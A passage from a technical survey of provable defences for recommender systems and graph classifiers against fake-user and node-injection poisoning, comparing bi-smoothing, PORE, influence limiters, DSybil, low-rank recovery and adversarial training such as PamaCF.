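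### Deleting users and ratings at random

Lai and colleagues treat the rating matrix as a graph in which every user and every item is a node, and every rating is a link between a user and an item. Each fake user adds a node with up to τ links. They write ρ for the number of fake users, which is e in PORE.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Delete each user, with all their ratings, with probability p_n.
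2. Delete each remaining rating with probability p_e.
3. Train a base recommender on what is left.
4. Let it vote for N′ items for each user who still has at least one rating.
5. Repeat with new random deletions, and recommend the N items with the most votes.

PORE's groups all have exactly s users, whereas here the number varies. With p_n = 0.8, an average of 189 of the 943 users in MovieLens-100k remain, which is close to PORE's default group size of 200.

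A fake user has no influence on a base recommender if step 1 deletes the account or step 2 deletes every one of its ratings. If each of the ρ fake users gives τ ratings, the probability that all the fake ratings vanish is

p̂ = (p_n + (1 − p_n) × p_e^τ)^ρ

The table gives this probability for three fake users with ten ratings each. The last column matters for item-based recommendation, which compares two films using only ratings from people who rated both.

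| p_n | p_e | p̂ | Ratings kept | Pairs of ratings by one user kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.51 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.73 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.94 | 2% | 2% |

At p_e = 0.5, a fake account that survives step 1 loses all ten ratings only about one time in a thousand, so p̂ hardly changes. At p_e = 0.9, it loses all ten about a third of the time, but each base recommender is then trained on only about 1,700 ratings, roughly one per film.

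The last two rows show that deleting more whole users is a better way to remove fake ratings. This holds in general. If the procedure keeps a fraction f of all ratings, a single fake user survives with probability

f × (1 + p_e + p_e² + … + p_e^(τ−1))

which is smallest when p_e is zero. Deleting individual ratings does have other advantages. With p_n = 0.8, each user takes part in about 20% of the base recommenders, compared with 2% when p_n = 0.98, so the same number of base recommenders gives ten times as many votes per user. More people are also represented in each training set. Whether this outweighs the lost pairs of ratings depends on the base algorithm.

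Deleting ratings without deleting users would work badly, because with p_n = 0 and p_e = 0.9, all 30 fake ratings are deleted only 4% of the time.

### How the condition relates to PORE's

The theorem uses the same counting argument as PORE's, with p̂ as the share of clean base recommenders. Let h be the share of base recommenders that include a given user:

h = (1 − p_n) × (1 − p_e^d)

Here d is the number of training ratings the user has given. As before, g_r is the r-th largest vote share in the reference set, and b_1 to b_w are the w = N − r + 1 largest shares outside it, from smallest to largest. By the published proof, at least r reference items stay on the list if

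p̂ × g_r > min over c = 1, …, w of [p̂ × (b_1 + … + b_c) + N′ × (1 − p̂) × h] / c

Dividing both sides by p̂ gives PORE's joint test, with a new value for the attacker's allowance σ:

- PORE: σ = (s/n) × (1/q_u − 1)
- bi-smoothing: σ = h × (1/p̂ − 1)

In PORE's formula, q_u, the share of a user's groups that contain no fake users, is approximately (1 − s/n)^e. If p_e = 0 and p_n = 1 − s/n, then h equals s/n and p̂ equals (1 − s/n)^ρ. The two certificates are then the same apart from the small difference between fixed and varying group sizes. The cap on ratings per fake user has no effect here, so the certificate also covers fake users who rate everything.

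The two differ when p_e is above zero. The table shows by how much, using the invented vote shares from the earlier worked example, with three test items and groups of about 200 users. The last column uses p_e = 0.9 and a cap of ten ratings.

| Test items guaranteed | Fake users tolerated, p_e = 0 | Fake users tolerated, p_e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |

The numbers at p_e = 0.5 are the same as at p_e = 0. The last column is optimistic because it assumes the base recommenders still agree as much after losing 90% of each remaining user's ratings.

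The condition that Lai and colleagues print is stricter than their proof requires because it omits the factor p̂ in front of the rivals' shares. The certificates it gives are still valid, but there are fewer of them. In the example with p_e = 0, the printed condition certifies robustness to 1, 2 and 4 fake users instead of 1, 3 and 5. If the experiments used the printed condition, their results understate what the method can guarantee.

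The condition also lacks PORE's separate limit for a single rival, which would be simple to add. This limit matters when base recommenders vote for several items. Suppose each votes for ten and the operator wants to guarantee all ten items on the list. The attacker then has to lift only one rival, but the formula in effect allows one contaminated base recommender to vote for that rival ten times. Even with unanimous votes, p̂ would have to exceed 10/11, whereas PORE's limit would require only 1/2.

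### The test on MovieLens-100k

Lai and colleagues compared the two methods on MovieLens-100k, using item-based recommendation, lists of ten recommendations and a cap of ten ratings per fake user. The PORE rows are from the rerun in the previous section. The columns give the number of fake users, and the values at zero are ordinary precision and recall.

| Measure | Method | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
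| Certified precision@10 | PORE | 0.203 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Certified precision@10 | Bi-smoothing | 0.209 | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| Certified recall@10 | PORE | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Certified recall@10 | Bi-smoothing | 0.174 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.021 |

With three fake users, bi-smoothing guarantees an average of 0.81 held-out films per user in a list of ten recommendations, a quarter of a film more than PORE. With ten fake users, the difference is only 0.03 films.

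The paper also reports the average certifiable radius, which is the sum of the certified values over every number of fake users from one upwards. For precision, the sum is 0.617 for bi-smoothing and 0.427 for PORE, a gain of 44%. For recall, the sums are 0.601 and 0.424.

### Why the comparison is not like for like

PORE's figures hold against fake users who rate any number of films, while the bi-smoothing figures hold only against those who rate at most ten. A certificate against a weaker attacker should be stronger, so the table does not show that bi-smoothing is better. A fairer test would compare both methods against fake users with no rating limit. Bi-smoothing would then have to use p_e = 0, since any other setting deletes ratings for no benefit, and it should perform about the same as PORE.

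A cap of ten is also very strict for this dataset. Genuine users in MovieLens-100k rated 106 films on average, and the dataset includes only people who rated at least 20. A fake user who kept to the cap would have fewer ratings than any genuine user, which is easy to detect. An attacker trying to make fake users look normal would have each of them rate more than ten films, and the certificate would no longer apply.

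Lai and colleagues justify the cap by noting that many attacks on graphs give an added node no more links than the average existing node has. Their tests on citation networks roughly follow this convention, with caps of five or ten where the averages are 5.7 and 3.5. On MovieLens-100k, the convention would set the cap at about 90 ratings, the average in the training data. At p_e = 0.9, a fake account that survived step 1 would then almost never lose all its ratings. For a cap of 90 to help as much as a cap of ten does at p_e = 0.9, p_e would have to be about 0.988, which would leave each remaining user with about one rating.

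The table of results also does not show how much of the published gain comes from the cap and how much from different settings. At fixed settings, the ratio between p̂ with the cap and p̂ without it grows with each additional fake user, so the advantage might be expected to grow too. In the table, it shrinks from 45% with three fake users to 20% with ten. This is only a hint that something besides the cap contributed, because the methods may have used different settings at each point.

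An operator could enforce the cap instead of assuming it. For example, the platform could train on only the first ten ratings from each new account until it had verified the account holder. Honest newcomers would then get recommendations based on at most ten of their ratings, and each of them would still count towards ρ. An attacker could respond by opening more accounts. Placing 100 fake ratings under a cap of ten takes ten accounts, and with p_n = 0.8 and p_e = 0.9 the procedure deletes all 100 ratings 25% of the time. If a single account gives all 100 ratings, the procedure deletes them all 80% of the time, even if it deletes only whole users. The cap is therefore most useful where accounts are expensive to create.

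### Users without ratings, and limits on added ratings

The proof compares the matrix before and after an attack, but the two have different numbers of rows. Lai and colleagues solve this by adding ρ empty rows to the clean matrix. A deleted user is then the same as a user with an empty row. This works only if empty rows have no effect on anyone else's recommendations.

Item-based recommendation meets this requirement because an empty row adds nothing to the similarity between two films. An algorithm that divides by the total number of users, or whose random starting values depend on the size of the matrix, might not. The method therefore excludes users without ratings from training. It also excludes them from the vote, since many recommenders cannot make recommendations for users who were not in the training data, so h depends on d, the number of ratings a user has given. At p_e = 0.9, a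 user with 17 training ratings who is kept in step 1 loses all of them 17% of the time. This almost never happens to a user with 90 ratings.

The version of the theorem in the paper's appendix also assumes that an attack at most doubles the number of links at any existing node. A film with three ratings could then receive only three fake ones, which would rule out most attempts to promote an obscure title. The assumption comes from the paper's node classification theorem, where an attacker can link fake nodes directly to the node being classified and so change how often it takes part in the vote. In a recommender, fake users rate items, so a genuine user's number of ratings stays the same. The recommender proof does not use the assumption, and the theorem in the main text omits it.

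### Why the cap works better for classifying nodes

Most of the paper is about a different task, predicting a label for each node in a network, such as the subject of a scientific paper in a citation network. The improvement there is much larger. With ten added nodes of up to five links each, bi-smoothing certified correct labels for 55% of the test nodes in Cora-ML and 43% in Citeseer, both citation networks. A method adapted from bagging certified none in Cora-ML and 0.1% in Citeseer.

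The difference comes from what lies at the other end of a link. In a citation network, a fake node links to other nodes that the procedure may also delete, and deleting either end removes the link. The probability that all the fake links vanish is therefore

(p_n + (1 − p_n) × (p_e + p_n − p_e × p_n)^τ)^ρ

With p_n = 0.9, p_e = 0 and ten fake nodes of five links each, this is 0.66. The recommender formula gives only 0.35 for the same numbers, because its procedure deletes users but never items. Deleting items as well would be awkward, since a base recommender cannot vote for a film missing from its training data.

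The gap matters because a label cannot be certified unless this probability exceeds one half, even if every vote agrees. For a top-10 list with one vote per base recommender, p̂ only has to exceed 1/11 to certify a single item, by the ceiling from the previous section.

In the experiments with 1,000 samples, the variant that excludes isolated nodes did best with p_e at 0 or 0.1. At those settings, nearly all the protection comes from deleting nodes. Higher values of p_e left too many nodes without links, and so without votes, although taking more samples reduced this problem.

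### Certifying many predictions against one attack

Like PORE, bi-smoothing allows the attacker to use different fake ratings against each user, which exaggerates what a single attack can do. A collective certificate avoids this by bounding how many predictions one attack can change at once. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed the first collective certificate for added nodes. It covers attacks on a classifier that has already been trained.

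The method uses the fact that a graph neural network with two layers predicts a node's label only from nodes at most two links away. An added node cannot affect a prediction unless some path of one or two links from it survives the random deletions. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each target node, find an upper limit on the probability that at least one such path survives. The limit depends on how many paths the attacker creates.
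2. Treat the node as lost if this limit reaches half the gap between the shares of its two leading labels.
3. Find the placement of the attacker's links that loses the most target nodes. Each fake node has at most τ links, and one placement must serve for all targets.
4. Count the remaining target nodes as certified.

Finding the exact worst placement is a hard combinatorial problem. The method replaces it with a linear program that lets the attacker place fractions of links. This can only overestimate the number of lost nodes, so the certificate is still valid. The largest cases took about a minute to solve.

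The table gives the share of 100 correctly classified target nodes that each approach certified. On Cora-ML, each added node could have up to six links, with p_e and p_n both 0.9. On Citeseer, each could have up to four links, with p_e = 0.9 and p_n = 0.8.

| Network | Added nodes | One node at a time | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 20 | 100% | 97.8% |
| Cora-ML | 100 | 100% | 90.0% |
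| Cora-ML | 120 | 0% | 88.0% |
| Cora-ML | 140 | 0% | 86.2% |
| Citeseer | 20 | 100% | 97.0% |
| Citeseer | 50 | 0% | 93.0% |
| Citeseer | 140 | 0% | 81.2% |

The sudden drop to zero follows from the formula for separate certificates. On Cora-ML at these settings, the probability that all fake links vanish falls below one half once the attacker adds more than 118 nodes. Beyond that number, no node can have a separate certificate, however clear its vote. The collective certificate declines gradually because the attacker has to use some of its limited links near each target.

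Separate certificates do better for small attacks because the linear program loses some accuracy. With up to 12 added nodes, the linear program certified about five percentage points fewer nodes than the exact calculation. An operator can calculate both from the same votes and use the better result.

This gain would be valuable for recommenders, but the method does not carry over directly. Fake users enter before training, and through the trained model they can affect recommendations for people who rated none of the same films. A collective certificate for recommenders would need a base algorithm whose training keeps that influence local. One possibility is to count how many people rated each pair of films and use the counts without adjusting for popularity. A fake user with ten ratings could then change the counts for only 45 of the roughly 1.4 million pairs in MovieLens-100k. But if those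 pairs involved popular films, the changes could still affect a large share of users.

*Trustworthy Graph Learning* (Lai, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes both methods, repeats the recommender theorem and its MovieLens results unchanged. Its chapter on the collective method reports tests only on the two citation networks. The chapter also proposes tighter versions of the optimisation and an extension to networks with more than two layers.

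### Later certificates for graphs

Later work on graphs has moved towards guarantees without sampling error. The partition method of Li and colleagues, described earlier, keeps each node's outgoing links together, so an added node changes only one vote. Another version divides the links among separate models, so a fake node with five links can change up to five votes. With 50 models, the guarantee covers at most 25 changed votes, which is five such nodes. Without a cap on links, a single node could change that many votes by itself.

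In tests with five links per added node, the version that keeps each node's links together did better than the stronger variant of bi-smoothing, while the version that divides individual links did worse than that variant. This fits the earlier calculation that randomly deleting whole users gives more protection than randomly deleting individual ratings. For a recommender, keeping each user's ratings together would make a cap on ratings per fake user unnecessary.

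Two other graph certificates would not cover a newly registered account, because both assume a fixed set of nodes. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) starts from a mathematical description of how very wide neural networks learn, and uses this to turn the search for the worst attack into an optimisation problem. The method uses knowledge of the model, which PORE's proof deliberately avoids, and the attacker can change only the features of existing nodes. A more recent method by Gosch and colleagues fills in missing labels and links, but it also keeps the set of nodes fixed.

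| Certificate | What the attacker can change | Attack before or after training | Tested on a recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 2023 | Added nodes with a capped number of links | Either | Yes, MovieLens-100k |
| Lai and colleagues, 2024 | Added nodes with a capped number of links | After | No |
| Gosch and colleagues, 2024 | Features of existing nodes | Before | No |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Nodes, links and features | Before | No |
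| Gosch and colleagues, 2026 | Labels, and links between existing nodes | Before | No |

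## Other provable limits on what fake users can do

PORE and the partition-based certificates use vote counts to limit what an attacker can do. They start from one snapshot of the rating matrix and assume nothing about how genuine users behave. Other proofs assume more, such as that the system later receives feedback on whether its recommendations were good, or that genuine tastes follow a simple pattern. Some of these limits hold against far more fake users than PORE's guarantees do, but most apply to an average or a running total rather than to one user's top-N list.

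### Making accounts earn their influence

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed giving each new account almost no influence and letting it earn more through useful ratings. They summarise the method in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). It runs separately for each target user, the person who receives the recommendations:

1. When someone rates an item, the system records how much the rating changes its prediction for the target user.
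2. When the target user later rates the same item, the system checks whether that change made the prediction better or worse, and by how much.
3. The system adds any improvement to the rater's balance and subtracts any damage. Each balance starts at c/e, where e is the number of fake users the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will accept.
4. For the rater's next item, the system scales down the effect of the rating so that the worst possible outcome costs no more than the balance.

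Damage here means the increase in prediction error summed over all items. A balance can never fall below zero, so the damage an account does can exceed the good it has already done by at most c/e. Together, e fake users can do at most c of damage. The proof does not depend on how many raters are honest.

However, the system also discards most of what a new genuine rater contributes. Suppose c is 1 and e is 1,000, so each balance starts at 0.001. In an idealised case, each genuine rating would improve a prediction by one unit if it counted fully. Only a thousandth of the first rating counts, which doubles the balance to 0.002. The balance keeps doubling until the rater reaches full influence after ten ratings. Those ten ratings could have improved predictions by ten units in total, but the system has used only about one.

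Planning for 2,000 fake users instead of 1,000 would mean losing only about one more rating from each genuine rater. Resnick and Sami prove that, in general, the information lost from each genuine rater grows no faster than log(e/c).

Resnick and Sami (2008) prove in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* that no other method can do fundamentally better. Their attacker uses fake users who rate at random. It takes many ratings to tell a well-informed rater from a lucky guesser, so a system that limits the influence of guessers must also limit that of informed newcomers. To withstand an unlimited number of fake users, a system would have to discard everything that genuine raters contribute.

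The logarithm compares well with PORE, where each additional fake user contaminates more of the groups. But the influence limiter needs a long shared history. A rater earns credit only by rating a film before the target user does, and if people chose films at random, two average MovieLens-1M users would have only about seven films in common. Many genuine raters would never reach full influence over a target user's recommendations. Treating a group of users as one target would help if they all received the same recommendations. Resnick and Sami leave open how to safely combine evidence from different targets.

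The limit also applies to net damage, so an attacker can improve predictions first and do damage later. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), which proposes reputations for people who rate notes on social media posts, acknowledges that a rater could rate many notes honestly and then exploit that reputation on a few targets. With the influence limiter, the attacker must first reduce prediction errors by as much as the later attack increases them. This may still be worthwhile for a seller who improves predictions for films and then promotes one expensive product.

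A more serious gap is that the method counts only the immediate effect of a rating. In collaborative filtering, a fake rating can also distort later predictions for other items, and the balance doesn't include that harm. Resnick and Sami call this an open problem. They consider the threat greater in recommender systems than in prediction markets, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can easily work out these later effects.

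### Limiting the number of bad recommendations

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009), in *DSybil*, also make voters earn trust, but they limit the number of bad items a user receives. Their method suits sites such as Digg, where people vote for news stories they like. A story is either good or bad for a given reader, who tells the system which it was after reading it. The system keeps a separate set of trust scores for each reader, and every voter's score starts at zero. With the settings in the paper and a threshold of 1, the rules are:

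- If the voters for a story have a combined trust of at least 1, the system recommends it. If no story reaches the threshold, the system picks one at random.
- If a random pick turns out to be good, its voters without any trust share 0.5 equally, and then the trust of all its voters doubles.
- If any recommended story turns out to be bad, the trust of all its voters halves.
- If a story that reached the threshold turns out to be good, nobody's trust changes.

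The last rule stops fake users from earning trust by voting for stories that already have enough support. Without it, each fake user could vote for good stories until their trust reached 1, then alone push a bad story over the threshold. The number of bad recommendations would grow in proportion to the number of fake users.

The guarantee depends on other people sharing the reader's taste, which means that they never or seldom vote for stories the reader finds bad. Let D be the smallest number of these people whose votes together cover a fraction f of the good stories. Let p be the minimum share of good stories in the pool, and let W and e be the largest numbers of genuine and fake voters on any one story. The bound is

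expected number of bad recommendations ≤ (1 + 2p)/(p × f) × D × ⌈log₂(4(W + e))⌉

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

The proof works by limiting how often random picks can double the trust of helpful voters. When a random pick is good and one of the D helpful voters has voted for it, that voter's trust doubles. Trust starts at no less than 0.5/(W + e). It cannot exceed 2, because a voter with a trust of 1 can alone bring a story to the threshold, and such stories no longer raise anyone's trust. Each helpful voter's trust can therefore double only about log₂(4(W + e)) times. Every random pick has a probability of at least p × f of causing such a doubling, so the expected number of random picks is also limited.

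Fake users can also gain trust from good random picks, but they lose at least 0.5 units of trust whenever they push a bad story over the threshold. Yu and colleagues calculate that each good random pick creates at most 1.5 units, enough to push three bad stories over the threshold. This is probably a slip, because under the printed rules the 0.5 that new voters share also doubles, so a pick can create up to 2 units, enough for four bad stories. Correcting this would raise the bound by a quarter when half the stories are good, but the bound would still grow with D and the logarithm of e. Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate of growth.

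The guarantee is useful only if D is small. Yu and colleagues checked whether it is with a year of Digg data, which contained about 45 million votes on 36,103 stories. Even if only one user in a hundred shared the reader's taste, fewer than five of these like-minded users were enough to cover 60% of the stories. If everyone had cast the same number of votes, covering that many stories would have taken at least 240. The number was so low because a few people voted far more than the rest, although removing the 100 heaviest voters barely changed it.

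Yu and colleagues then calculated the bound for a reader who reads 20 stories a day from a daily pool of 100 good and 100 bad ones. An average story had 1,239 genuine votes. With up to ten billion fake votes on each story, at most about 12% of the recommended stories would be bad over the year. The limit fell to about 6% if the attack began after the reader had used the system for a day, and to about 4% if it began after a month. Without an attack, 1.3% of the recommendations were bad.

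New readers get much less protection. Even if a single like-minded voter covered 60% of the good stories, the formula would allow about 300 bad recommendations with ten billion fake votes per story. A reader who started during the attack would get about that many from random choice in the first month, when they would read only 600 stories. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that time matters, and show that the number of votes people cast over their lifetimes on the site matters far more than the number of honest users.

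The guarantee is also limited for lists, because when DSybil recommends several stories at once, the bound counts only the one the reader chooses. The bound assumes that the reader chooses at least as well as by picking at random. DSybil doesn't suit star ratings, since every item must be good or bad.

DSybil's bound holds for any number of fake accounts over time, but it grows with the number of fake votes on a single story. To limit that number, Yu and colleagues propose that each account solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week once votes on a story pass a threshold such as one billion. An attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast ten billion votes on one story.

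Money can serve the same purpose. *Anduin* (2026) describes a reputation system for a marketplace where AI agents trade, and proves that an attacker's spending limits how far they can raise the rating of a seller they control, however many identities they create. One version treats payments as pipes and ratings as the flow through them, so all the influence of the fake identities has to pass through pipes the attacker has paid for. This avoids the impossibility result for unlimited fake users because extra accounts add no influence. Free services such as video sites would need some other scarce resource.

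### Limiting the average distortion of predictions

The guarantee in Van Roy and Yan's *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) depends on the type of algorithm and doesn't require feedback on individual raters. They study algorithms that give a probability for every rating a user might give a product, such as a 70% chance of liking it. An algorithm is linear if training it on two sets of users together gives the weighted average of the probabilities it would learn from each set alone. Such an algorithm averages separate estimates of what someone's tastes might be, one from each user in the training data.

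Let φ be the fraction of users in the training data who are fake, and let k be the number of products the target user has rated. The bound is

average distortion ≤ (1/k) × ln(1/(1 − φ))

Distortion here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the algorithm's predictions with and without the fake users, averaged over the k products. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm, all the genuine ratings and the order in which the target user will rate products.

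The proof starts from the fact that, if a fraction φ of the users are fake, a linear algorithm still gives every combination of tastes at least 1 − φ times the probability it had without them. The divergence between the two distributions over complete sets of tastes is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − φ)). By the chain rule of information theory, this divergence is the sum of the divergences for each product in turn, given the ratings so far. The limit on the sum doesn't depend on k, so the limit on the average falls as k grows.

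Intuitively, the target user's own ratings show which other users resemble them. Fake users do harm only if they cause wrong predictions, and then the target user's next ratings contradict the fake ones and reduce the fake users' weight.

On a rating scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in the predicted rating is at most the square root of half the bound. For the attack described earlier, with 60 fake users on MovieLens-1M, φ would be just under 1%. If the recommender were linear, the typical distortion over an average user's 125 training ratings would be at most 0.006, or about 0.025 stars on a five-star scale.

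This average can hide a large effect on one product. The fixed total does limit the distortion of each product, although Van Roy and Yan state that their results give no guarantee for individual products. That limit does not shrink as the user rates more products. In the MovieLens-1M example it is about 0.28 stars, which could easily move a film into or out of a top-10 list.

Van Roy and Yan overlook this in one of their examples. A system that predicts with 80% accuracy whether users will like a product faces an attack in which 10% of the data is fake. They conclude that the system can keep its accuracy at 75% by asking each user to rate 21 products before it makes recommendations. But the bound covers the average of all predictions up to that point, including early ones the user never sees. Fake users could copy genuine tastes on the first 21 products and deviate only on the next one.

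Suppose 55% of the relevant genuine users like that next product and every fake user dislikes it. The overall share who like it falls to 49.5%, so the system changes its prediction from "like" to "dislike". The prediction is now right 45% of the time instead of 55%, a loss of ten percentage points, while the limit in the example is five. A seller who wants to promote or demote a single product would attack in this way.

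The bound also assumes that the target user rates products according to the probabilities the algorithm would have learned from genuine data. This is reasonable if those probabilities are accurate, but people with unusual tastes may see larger distortions.

### Why nearest-neighbour methods lack this property

Van Roy and Yan prove by example that no such bound holds for nearest-neighbour methods, which base predictions on the users most similar to the target. In their example, all genuine users like the odd-numbered products and dislike the even-numbered ones. The products come in pairs, and each genuine user has rated both products in a pair or neither. There is exactly one genuine user for each possible combination of rated pairs.

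For each genuine user, the attacker creates a fake one who copies all that user's ratings and fills in the missing pairs with the opposite of the truth. Half the users in the data are then fake. When the system predicts the first product of a new pair, its nearest neighbours form three groups of equal size:

- genuine users who have rated the new pair correctly
- the fake copies of those users, whose ratings of the pair are also correct
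- fake users who copied someone without a rating for the pair, and who rate it wrongly

For the first product of the pair, the system predicts a rating of 2/3 when the correct rating is 1. It predicts the second correctly, because the target user's rating of the first has ruled out the wrong neighbours. But the next pair has a new group of fake users who have agreed with the target user on every product so far. The root-mean-square distortion therefore stays at about 0.24 however many products the target user rates.

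Van Roy and Yan got a similar result with Netflix film ratings. They trained three algorithms on 4,000 genuine users' ratings of 500 films, and added enough fake users to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the data. The fake users gave the top score to half of the films and otherwise imitated the usual distribution of ratings. The distortion always stayed below the bound for the linear algorithm and for a naive Bayes algorithm, which sorts users into types. The nearest-neighbour algorithm's distortion was far above it.

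Robustness did not make the algorithms less accurate. Without an attack, naive Bayes had the smallest prediction errors for users with long histories, and the nearest-neighbour algorithm had the largest. But Van Roy and Yan concede that none of the three algorithms could compete with Netflix's own system.

The guarantee for naive Bayes is weaker than the one for linear algorithms. It holds only in the limit of very large datasets and only if the fake users' rows are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but a real attacker can coordinate the rows.

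Neither base algorithm from the PORE experiments has this guarantee. Item-based recommendation is a nearest-neighbour method that compares products instead of users, and Van Roy and Yan expect their negative result to apply to it too. BPR fits the numbers for all users and items jointly, so it does not average separate contributions. An operator who wanted the bound would have to change the algorithm, whereas PORE works with any base algorithm.

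Van Roy and Yan considered measuring the change in the quality of the top-N list instead. They decided against it because that measure is not a convex function of the predictions, which makes it hard to analyse. Their measures are closer to the prediction errors that Netflix used to judge its algorithms.

### Recovering genuine preferences exactly

Chen, Xu and colleagues prove the strongest kind of result, that the recommender can completely remove the effect of fake users. They published a first version in 2011 and a fuller one, *Matrix Completion with Column Manipulation*, in 2016. Instead of voting, their method relies on the assumption that the complete matrix of genuine preferences has low rank. This means that a small number r of underlying tastes, such as a liking for comedies or old films, explains every genuine user's ratings.

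The method first trims the data of accounts with unusually many ratings. It then looks for two matrices, with one column per user, that add up to the remaining observed ratings. One has low rank and represents the genuine users. The other is zero except in the columns of a few suspected fake users. Finding the lowest possible rank directly would take too much computation, so the method minimises a convex substitute for the rank plus a penalty on the total size of the suspicious columns.

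With high probability, the method recovers the genuine users' preferences exactly under four conditions:

- The matrix of genuine preferences has low rank.
- Its information is spread over many users and items, so that no small part of the matrix determines a taste alone.
- The observed ratings of genuine users are a random sample of their preferences, and there are enough of them.
- The fraction of fake users is below a limit that rises with the share of ratings observed and falls as the rank increases.

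The fake users can give any ratings to any items. Chen and colleagues also show that their trade-off between the number of ratings, the number of fake users and the rank is close to the best possible.

An example shows why such a limit must exist. Suppose the users of MovieLens-1M fell into ten equal groups, each with identical tastes. The average film has about 253 ratings, so about 25 members of each group would have rated it. An attacker could add 25 fake users who agree with one group on every other film but give this film the opposite score. No algorithm could then tell which 25 raters were fake, because the data would fit both possibilities equally well. For a film that only one member of the group has rated, a single fake user would be enough.

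If the conditions hold, the result covers every top-N list, because a recommender that knows the genuine preferences exactly can produce the correct list for every genuine user. But an operator can't confirm the conditions from data that may already contain fake users. Real preferences are also only approximately low-rank, and people don't choose films to rate at random. The theorem is a good reason to expect the method to work on suitable data, but it doesn't give a platform a certificate for a particular user.

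### Certifying a trained model against altered inputs

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2020) certify a recommender against a different attack in *Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations for Factorization Machines*. A factorization machine uses features such as a user's age group, device and recent purchases to predict, for example, whether the user will click on an item. It adds up a weight for each feature that is present and a term for each pair of features.

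The attacker in this work can switch a limited number of features on or off after training. The method bounds how far any permitted changes could move the score. If the score cannot cross the threshold between a click and no click, the prediction is certified against all such changes. The method also looks for specific changes that reverse a prediction, which prove that it is not robust.

The certificate treats the model's weights as fixed, so it does not cover the changes that fake users can cause to those weights by joining before training. It could still be useful alongside a defence against fake users, for example where people can easily falsify their own profile data.

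### How the guarantees compare

| Method | What it limits | Against whom | Main assumption | Does it cover one user's top-N list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence limiter (Resnick and Sami) | Total immediate increase in prediction errors for a target user | Up to e fake users | The target user later rates the same items | No |
| DSybil (Yu and colleagues) | Expected number of bad items a user consumes | Any number of fake users over time, with at most e votes on one item | A few like-minded people vote for most of the good items | No, only the item the user chooses |
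| *Anduin* | The rating of a seller the attacker controls | Any number of fake identities | Influence requires real spending | No |
| Linear algorithms (Van Roy and Yan) | Average distortion of predictions | Fake users who make up a fraction φ of the data | The algorithm averages separate contributions from each user | No |
| Corrupted-column recovery (Chen and colleagues) | Errors in the recovered preferences, which are zero | A limited fraction of fake users | Genuine preferences have low rank, and the observed ratings are a random sample | Yes, indirectly, for every genuine user |
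| Factorization machine certificate (Liu and colleagues) | Whether a single prediction can change | Someone who alters input features after training | The trained model is free of tampering | No |

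## Certificates compared with robust training

Robust training makes a recommender tolerate fake users instead of removing them, but it comes with no proof of robustness. It needs far less computation than a certificate, and researchers test it against hundreds of fake users instead of a few. In published tests it often halves the exposure an attacker gains, and one method reduces it to zero. But one newer attack gains more exposure against a defended recommender than an older attack gains against an undefended one.

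### Training against disturbed embeddings

BPR and many other recommenders score an item by the dot product of the user's and the item's embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Fake users do damage by shifting the embeddings the system learns, while leaving genuine ratings unchanged. Adversarial collaborative filtering prepares the model for such shifts by perturbing the embeddings during training.

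At each step, the method finds the small change to the embeddings that would make the recommendations worst. It then trains the model to do well both with and without that change. The quantity to minimise is

L(Θ) + λ × L(Θ + Δ)

Here Θ is all the embeddings, and L is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model ranks items badly. Δ is the most damaging change of size at most ε, and λ sets the weight given to the loss after that change. Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), an influential version from 2018, uses the same ε for everyone.

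Unlike a detector, this defence doesn't require assumptions about what fake users look like. But the disturbance is only a proxy for an attack, and the method doesn't guarantee that 60 fake users will move an embedding by less than ε.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, found that a user's recommendations improve as ε grows, up to a point that differs between users, and then get much worse. Their method, PamaCF, therefore gives each user a separate limit:

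limit for user u = ρ × sigmoid((‖u‖ − average length) / average length)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the user's embedding, ρ is a setting shared by all users, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A user whose embedding has average length gets a limit of 0.5ρ, and one whose embedding is twice as long gets 0.73ρ. Training starts with ordinary passes through the data and then switches to the combined loss. Values of ρ between 0.7 and 0.9 worked best.

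### What the theory behind PamaCF proves

Zhang and colleagues prove their results for a simplified recommender with one item, which each user either likes or dislikes. User embeddings are scattered around a vector ū for users who like the item and around −ū for users who dislike it. The item's embedding starts as the average of the users' embeddings, with the sign reversed for users who dislike it. The system predicts "like" if the dot product of the user's and item's embeddings is positive, and a user's error is the probability that this prediction is wrong.

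The first theorem shows that, after some ordinary training, one more pass with the adversarial loss leaves a lower error than one more ordinary pass. The second extends this to data with fake users, if no number in a fake user's embedding exceeds a set size. The other two theorems give upper and lower bounds on how much each adversarial pass reduces the error, with and without fake users. Both bounds rise with ε, which is the argument for using the largest disturbance each user can tolerate.

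All four theorems assume that the two groups of users are far apart compared with the scatter within each group. They also require ε to stay below a limit that depends on the length of the user's embedding.

The proven advantage may have little to do with the disturbance. Apart from a constant and the length of the embedding, the bounds depend on the factor

(1 + λ) / (1 − ηλε/‖u‖)

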